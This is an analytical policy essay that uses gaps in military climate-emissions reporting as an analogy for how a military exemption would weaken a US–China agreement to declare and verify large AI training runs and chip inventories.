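Some governments publish fuller figures outside the UN system. Parkinson compared these with the figures reported to the UN for five countries. The table shows direct emissions for 2022, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

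| Country | UN military categories | National defence figures | Difference | Main omissions from the UN figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.30 | 37.19 | 115% | Overseas operations |
| United Kingdom | 1.51 | 2.28 | 51% | Bases and army vehicles |
| Germany | 0.85 | 1.19 | 40% | Overseas operations |
| Australia | 0.73 | 1.13 | 55% | Bases and overseas operations |
| Canada | 0.31 | 0.96 | 210% | Overseas operations, bases and land vehicles |

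The national figures were on average 94 per cent higher than the UN figures, and Parkinson suggests roughly doubling the latter to estimate direct military emissions. Doubling is about right for the five countries combined, because the United States dominates the total, but it would overstate emissions for a typical country in the table, since the median difference was 55 per cent.

A government's own figures can give false assurance. In 2021 the British defence ministry said that defence produced half of central government's emissions. Parkinson found that this figure covered bases but left out operations and combat vehicles, and that the true share was 75 per cent. Others widely repeated the lower figure.

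### How researchers estimated the missing part

The most widely used estimate of the military share of world emissions is 5.5 per cent. It comes from Parkinson and Cottrell (2022), in *Estimating the Military’s Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, who extrapolated from the few armed forces with usable data. For each region, their calculation amounts to:

carbon footprint = base emissions per head × active personnel × (1 + ratio of mobile to base emissions) × supply-chain multiplier

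Base emissions were about 5 tonnes per head in Britain and Germany and 13 in the United States. Mobile emissions, from aircraft, ships and vehicles, ranged from 0.7 times base emissions in Germany to 2.6 times in Britain. The supply-chain multiplier adds the emissions from making weapons and other supplies.

Data are missing for Asia and Oceania, so Parkinson and Cottrell assumed 9 tonnes per head, halfway between the American and European figures. With 9.3 million personnel, that gives 84 million tonnes from bases. Adding mobile emissions raises the total to about 143 million tonnes at the German ratio or 302 million at the British one. Multiplying by 5.8 for supply chains gives a footprint of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 billion tonnes. About half the world estimate therefore depends on an informed guess about emissions per head.

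The method puts emissions from military bases and operations at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the global total, and the full military footprint at 3.3 to 7.0 per cent. Parkinson and Cottrell thought the low end was not credible, because most large armed forces rely on energy-intensive equipment. They chose estimates of 1.0 per cent for bases and operations and 5.5 per cent for the full footprint.

Parkinson and Cottrell calculated the range by varying only the ratio of mobile to base emissions, although they believe it also covers the likely error in the other inputs. The supply-chain multiplier is a particular weakness. A British study put it at 3.6 but captured only 62 per cent of the armed forces' own emissions, because the national inventory under-reported them. Parkinson and Cottrell therefore divided 3.6 by 0.62 to get 5.8. Without this correction, their central estimate would have been about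 3.4 per cent.

Later evidence supports the correction. Norway is the only country known to monitor its military supply chain extensively, and its data suggest that supply chains can produce more than 80 per cent of a military footprint, which implies a multiplier above 5. Data from one small, wealthy country cannot establish the figure for China or India, but Norway's report provided a check that did not exist in 2022.

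Partial reports helped outsiders estimate what was missing, but the useful ones were mostly detailed figures that a few governments published themselves. Outsiders can use such figures to calculate ratios, such as emissions per head, and apply them elsewhere. They can't do this with an entry that is blank or combines military emissions with others. Parkinson and Cottrell found the military data in UN reports too poor to support any useful conclusion except that reporting had to improve.

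The emissions missing from climate reports are smaller than the 5.5 per cent. Most of that figure comes from supply chains, and a country's inventory should already count a tank factory's emissions under industry. Emissions from bases and operations are closer to what the military categories should contain, and states already count some of those under civilian headings. The emissions that no national total includes are therefore probably well below 1 per cent of the world total.

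*Military climate strategies* (Parkinson, 2026) still uses the 2022 global estimate of 5.5 per cent, which no newer figure has replaced. Based on a review of 11 studies, it also reports that each extra $100 billion of military spending raises emissions by about 32 million tonnes. At that rate, the rise in world military spending in 2024 added roughly 70 million tonnes. The 5.5 per cent leaves out the damage done by war. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites an estimate of 230 million tonnes for Russia's war in Ukraine up to February 2025.

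### Whether the exemption became normal

Parkinson and Cottrell come close to making the legitimisation objection themselves. They trace the poor data to the Kyoto exemptions, and argue that this lack of good data led climate scientists to overlook armed forces and led governments to neglect them when negotiating targets. They note that the IPCC's sixth assessment report barely discusses military emissions. The IPCC also updated its inventory guidelines in 2019 without closing the loopholes.

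National policies also neglect military emissions. Parkinson's 2026 review of 26 armed forces, nearly all in democracies, found that only four had targets up to 2035 for all emissions from their fuel and purchased energy. The United States had abandoned its targets. NATO's targets applied only to the assets it controls directly, not to its members' forces, and it had published no emissions figures since setting them.

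The Kyoto exemption is only one possible cause. Every strategy Parkinson reviewed said that climate measures would not compromise military capability, as the Pentagon had argued in 1997. Governments that put readiness first would probably have protected their armed forces even without that precedent. China did not need the exemption, since Kyoto set no limit on its emissions.

Climate reporting forms may have given outsiders a basis for demanding data on military emissions. Campaigners can point to an empty category, compare it with a defence ministry's accounts and publish the difference every year, as charities do with shadow reports on torture. In 2021, 225 organisations endorsed a joint call for governments to commit to dealing with military emissions. NATO has also adopted guidelines for reporting them.

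These efforts have been more successful at producing criticism than disclosure. Parkinson found public figures for direct emissions and purchased energy for only seven of NATO's 12 largest spenders. According to *Decarbonise the Military*, Britain has published its direct military emissions since 2010, long before the 2021 campaign. Legislators do not always push for openness. In 1998, American senators attacked the Kyoto agreement for restricting the armed forces too much.

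Parkinson and Cottrell both worked for organisations that campaign on military issues when they published the 2022 estimate, and those organisations have an interest in presenting the gap as large and neglected. But readers can easily check the decline in reporting in the UN submissions. The evidence supports a modest version of the legitimisation objection. The exemption gave officials a precedent and made the gap easier to leave alone, but it probably did not create governments' reluctance to limit their armed forces.

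### Why military AI would be harder to estimate

Outsiders can estimate military fuel use from things they can count or buy data on, such as troops, aircraft, flying hours and fuel contracts. The ratios of fuel use to these quantities are also fairly stable. For example, energy use per head at Britain's military bases hardly changed in more than ten years. An estimate of hidden AI capacity would have to start from the supply of chips, and even a good count of chips would not show what the armed forces had trained on them.

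States also gain little by hiding fuel use. Detailed figures might reveal how intensively a force is training, which is presumably why the guidelines allow states to combine them. But the United States published its totals for years, and Ukraine has reported some military emissions while at war. A government that disclosed what its military AI can do, however, could lose an advantage over its rivals.

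An error in a climate estimate is also less dangerous than one in an AI report. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whether it comes from a fighter jet or an airliner, so missing 1 per cent of emissions means underestimating the problem by about 1 per cent. A single secret AI system, however, could matter more than all the civilian systems in a report.

Climate reporting is an easy case for closing a gap in military reporting. Governments had little to lose by publishing the data, outsiders could estimate much of it anyway, and the forms already had a place for it. Yet barely half of the leading countries fill in that part of the form. A military exemption in an AI agreement would probably be harder to remove.

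## A compute declaration that exempts military data centres

Talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with AI incidents and testing methods, not with how much computing capacity each side has. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sketches a more demanding agreement, in which neither government could carry out an AI training run above a set amount of computation without declaring it in advance and accepting monitoring. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, offers this as a test case, not a draft treaty. The sketch contains no military exemption, but adding one helps to show what others would still learn from the declarations and how the parties could make them more useful.

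The agreement would give each side warning of the other's large training runs but would not limit how capable AI could become. Daley thinks both sides might want this if they expect development to continue and neither expects a short lead to last. A government that expected the winner of the race to stay ahead for good would have little reason to give warning.

### What each side would file

In Daley's sketch, national law in each country would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrow reports on how these organisations used their chips. It would compare the reports with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for controlled access to a site if the reports and evidence did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what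 counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

The right-hand column below adds the military exemption.

| What each side files | How the secretariat could check it | With military sites exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of each large training run | Compare it with chip use, network traffic and power use at the site | Civilian runs only |
| Inventory of chips | Count chips at the site and compare the total with estimates of supply | Civilian chips only, so the total need not match the supply |
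| Records of chip use | Look for chip time that the records do not explain | Works only at sites with no secret defence work |
| Access to a suspicious site | Send inspectors under agreed limits | The state can refuse by saying that the site is military |

Daley leaves the size limit open. If it were 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would reach it in about 290 days, one of 100,000 in 29 days, and one of 250,000 in 12 days. These figures assume that each chip achieves 40 per cent of the roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second it can perform. An annual report like those on plutonium would come too late. Daley makes a similar point about detection, which gives no warning if it comes after a state has trained and copied the model.

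### What the exemption removes

The secretariat could check civilian sites with a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and verifiers test the register, for example by running some of the work again. The data centre then shows that the registered work leaves too little chip time for a violation.

At the assumed speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 80,000 chips has 173 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verifiers confirm how it used 160 million of them, the other 13 million are too few for a secret run of that size. But if the armed forces rent half the site for classified work, about 86 million chip-hours are unexplained, which is more than enough. Developers can also spread one training run across several sites, so six sites with 13 million unexplained chip-hours each would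 have enough between them.

The exemption also lets new chips legally leave the monitored system. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks every new chip into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. If armed forces can keep buying chips for exempt sites, inspectors have to keep searching.

Exempting military data centres would weaken a rule on research more than a rule on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checking whether chips are doing forbidden research would give high confidence only if the checks covered virtually all the relevant clusters. It also describes how a violator might develop a method on secret chips and then use a larger, monitored cluster for the main training run.

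Some researchers would reject the exemption. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a system that monitors the compute used to develop military AI in all participating countries. It suggests that compute may be a better guide to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally, a hypothesis that it says still needs research.

Negotiators have faced a similar choice before. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The two countries were able to sign a treaty later that year because it exempted underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, and both continued to conduct them.

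### What outsiders can find without inspectors

An exemption would matter less if outsiders could find and count military data centres themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 estimates, based on data from the research organisation Epoch AI, suggest that they can only partly do so. There were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had located the facilities for only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total.

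Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million chips to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The 15 per cent figure also understates what a determined search could find, because Epoch looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources.

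Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat. It needs large cooling towers or chillers, even though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building that small is unusual. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

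The threshold of 10 megawatts comes from a single analysis of satellite images. Its software recognised every data centre above that level and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They do not consider consumer graphics chips, legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

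A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips may be easier to notice than the 10-megawatt figure suggests. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that such a cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, including networking and other equipment. If a state hid one on the seabed, the paper finds, power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised industrial building more likely than a seabed one.

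Satellites can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. An undeclared 150-megawatt site would be strong evidence of a breach under Daley's version of the agreement, but it might be lawful if military data centres were exempt.

### Counting the unexplained chips

Outsiders can also compare a state's declaration with an estimate of its total chip supply. Suppose analysts estimate that a state holds 1.5 million chips, give or take 10 per cent, or between 1.35 and 1.65 million. The state declares 1.2 million at civilian sites and lawfully omits its military chips.

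unexplained chips = estimated supply − declared chips

The declaration leaves between 150,000 and 450,000 chips unaccounted for. All of them may be in lawful military sites, or some may be in a concealed civilian project, and the declaration gives no way to tell which.

If the state also declares a single military total of 250,000 chips, without saying where they are, it will have declared 1.45 million altogether. At most 200,000 chips are then unexplained, and possibly none. That is a large improvement, but others still cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, which could exceed the assumed training limit in about a month.

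The limit is now the accuracy of the supply estimate. Even if the state had declared exactly 1.5 million chips, a 10 per cent error in the estimate would leave room for 150,000 undeclared chips. The table shows the effect of a more accurate estimate.

| Error in the supply estimate | Unexplained chips, civilian declaration only | Unexplained chips, with the military total | Can others exclude a hidden cluster of 100,000? |
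|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150,000–450,000 | 0–200,000 | No |
| 5% | 225,000–375,000 | 0–125,000 | No |
| 3% | 255,000–345,000 | 5,000–95,000 | Yes, with the military total |
| 1% | 285,000–315,000 | 35,000–65,000 | Yes, with the military total |

Without a military total, a better supply estimate hardly helps, because it gives a more precise count of the unexplained chips (about 300,000) but not how many of them are exempt. With the total, an estimate accurate to within 3 per cent would also show that the state had left something out, because even the lowest possible number of unexplained chips would be above zero.

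A small shortfall would not prove deceit, since some chips will be broken or sitting in warehouses. The gap in the American plutonium records was about 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium the government had produced or acquired. The same share of 1.5 million chips would be about 38,000.

A register of chips could reduce the error. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a system that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record its movements from factory to destruction, much as nuclear accountants track plutonium. Few factories make these chips, so inspectors could monitor production more easily than search for data centres. But the register would be weakest for chips sold before it began. It would also conflict with the exemption, because a record of every sale to the armed forces would reveal the military total even if the state did not want to declare it.

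A military total doesn't show how the chips are used. The 250,000 chips could be translating intercepted messages, planning deliveries of spare parts or training a model larger than any civilian one. If the total is true, between 250,000 and 450,000 chips are still outside monitoring, most of them held by the military.

### Why access can make an agreement harder

Inspections of military sites would answer more of these questions, but could also reveal secrets unrelated to compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement must reveal enough for a rival to detect cheating, but not so much that the rival gains a military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides will not reach an agreement.

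Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. If the first state admits no inspectors, an agreement can hold only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. S is the value of the agreement it would forfeit, and G is its gain if the secret project succeeds. The project costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. If it does not succeed, the rival has a chance τ of detecting it. The factor δ, less than 1, reduces the weight of future gains and losses.

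In an invented case, S is 2, G is 4, k is 0.1, λ is 20 per cent and δ is 0.9. The agreement can hold if the rival has at least an 18 per cent chance of detecting a project in each period. If G, the value of success, is 6 instead of 4, the required chance rises to 43 per cent. The rival therefore needs better detection when a government expects advanced AI to be more decisive.

In the model, inspectors raise the chance of detection but may also improve the rival's prospects in a war or arms race. Even voluntary reports can have this effect if the rival can infer other facts from them. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three historical cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Britain resisted inspections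 between the world wars for fear of revealing its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor without entering the other's territory.

States can avoid some of the exposure. Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that they can limit what an inspector's instruments record and let the inspected side confirm those limits. But no instrument can make it safe to share a list of military bases, because an adversary could use the list to choose targets.

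Daley adds that AI could make the problem worse. A rival could use AI to combine harmless-looking compliance records with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data, and work out how a laboratory schedules its experiments. A government that feared this would release less data. Its rival would then be less certain about compliance and would ask for more access, which would increase the government's fear.

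A military exemption avoids that cycle at the most sensitive sites, but leaves permanent uncertainty about them. Four design changes could reduce the uncertainty without opening those sites to routine inspection.

### A duty to say that the exemption is in use

The simplest change is to forbid states from leaving the military lines blank. Each state would have to declare whether it had large military data centres and, if it did, give a broad reason for exempting them, such as intelligence analysis or weapons research. If a state declared that it had none and someone later found one, the false declaration would be a documented violation.

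The United States and China would reveal little by answering, since each already assumes the other has military AI. A smaller state might reveal a programme nobody had suspected. Frequent statements would also reveal more than annual ones, because a notice for every exempt training run would show how fast the armed forces were working.

Large powers could write "yes, for national security" every year and others would learn nothing, so somebody with access to secrets would have to test the reason. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check for AI systems that can launch cyberattacks without a person approving each one. A government would have to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising such a system for certain offensive operations. The committee could question the technical staff in private,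 because it is easier to write a false notice than to give consistent false testimony.

Although the proposal concerns the use of weapons, a committee could examine claims to a data-centre exemption in the same way. However, Malik and colleagues reviewed oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such notices today. They also found no comparable institution in China, so the questioning would do more to reassure American legislators than to reassure either government about the other.

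### One military total without locations

Declaring the total number of military chips, as in the 250,000-chip example, lets others distinguish declared military chips from unexplained ones. The total would be more useful if the state also had to report chip transfers between civilian and military sites. Otherwise, the state could move chips out of a monitored data centre shortly before a large training run and return them afterwards.

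A rival could learn from the total how much computing capacity the armed forces could use in a war, and from successive totals how fast it was growing. The total would not identify any targets. Rounding could hide small changes, as it does in the plutonium reports. If states rounded to the nearest 50,000 chips, the true figure could be up to 25,000 higher or lower, which is small compared with a supply error of 150,000.

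The main objection is that nobody could check the total directly. In the example, any figure from 150,000 to 450,000 would fit the supply estimate. A state could declare a high figure to intimidate its rival or to cover chips hidden elsewhere. It could also declare a low one to look restrained, though this would leave more chips unexplained and might attract suspicion. The total is therefore most useful where the supply estimate is already good.

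### Sealed declarations

A state might be willing to list the locations of its military data centres if nobody else could read the list yet. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) designed a way to do this for North Korea's nuclear programme. Their method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of digits. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find a different file that produces the same string. A state can therefore publish the string now and the file later, and others can confirm that the file has not changed.

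A single hash would force the state to reveal the whole list or nothing, so the scheme uses a tree of hashes:

1. The state lays a grid over its map. For every grid point it writes a statement, which either describes a site or says that there is none.
2. It adds a secret random number to each statement, so that a rival cannot guess the contents and test the guess, and then calculates a hash.
3. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash is left.
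4. It publishes only that final hash, which commits it to every statement on the map.
5. To open one statement later, it reveals the statement and the few hashes that connect it to the published one. The other statements stay secret.

A grid covering North Korea with points roughly a mile apart has about 151,000 statements, although Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 real sites. Opening one statement would require 18 connecting hashes because the tree has 18 levels.

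For AI, the parties would have to narrow the exemption. A state would have to include every large military data centre in its sealed list, and only the listed ones would stay closed to inspectors. If a satellite then found a suspicious building, the rival could name the coordinates and the state would open its sealed statement for that location. A listed building would be exempt, but if the state had declared no site there, inspectors could make a special visit, as in the original scheme. If they found a large data centre, the state would have broken its duty to declare it, whatever the chips were for, and the opened statement would document the violation. The rival would not learn the locations of the other listed sites.

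Publishing the final hash would reveal almost nothing. Opening the statements later would reveal more, because each one would confirm a suspicion, and a rival could name hundreds of places as guesses. The parties would need a limit on requests, which they might find as hard to agree on as the number of inspections in 1963. The rival would reveal intelligence too, since each request would show what its satellites or informants had found.

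A weakness in the hash function could also expose the list or let a state change it. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the seal holds if at least one is secure. Each side could then contribute a function it trusts.

Sealing a statement prevents a state from changing it later, but does not show that it was true. In the original scheme, inspectors visit the sites as the state reveals them, but under a military exemption the listed military sites would stay closed to them. A state could therefore list an ordinary warehouse as a military data centre, and nobody could check. It could also refuse to open a statement or to admit inspectors to an unlisted building, but either refusal would be a visible breach if the agreement required it to do both.

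The list would also go out of date as states built new sites and moved chips. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) addresses this problem by linking each sealed record to the one before it. Mathematical proofs show that every change follows the treaty's rules without revealing the change. Similar proofs could show that the sealed entries for military chips add up to the declared total. The team behind the warhead system demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

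The warhead system relies on records that the United States and Russia already keep for their own use. Perry and Zhukov expect those records to be accurate because losing track of a warhead would be dangerous. Armed forces have less reason to track computer chips as carefully, so even an honest sealed list might contain many errors.

### A ban on mixing military and civilian work

The parties could also forbid classified military work at declared sites, so that all the chip time there would need a civilian explanation. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the ban would let compute accounting check again for undeclared uses of declared clusters, but it would not restore the search for undeclared clusters.

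Separation matters because verification is harder when military and civilian activities look alike and share facilities. Daley illustrates this with a comparison from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo but can do as many different jobs as a fermenter. The ban would remove the legal excuse for refusing to explain what the data centre's chips are doing, though it would not make their activity any easier to interpret.

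The ban would make inspections of civilian sites less risky for the state, because inspectors would find no military secrets there. But armed forces that now rent commercial capacity would need their own data centres, which satellites could find and an enemy could attack. A rival could also track how many chips left the civilian sites to estimate how much military work had moved.

Defence ministries would object to the expense and to losing access to the newest commercial clusters. The parties would also have to decide what counts as military. A ban on all defence customers would apply even to an army's payroll processing, while a ban on only classified work would still allow much unclassified military research.

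The ban would separate chips but not the models trained on them. A company could train a model at a declared site, report the run correctly and then sell the model to a defence ministry. The ministry could copy it to an exempt data centre and adapt it there with far less computation than the original training needed. Even without the exemption, the adaptation could stay below the size limit.
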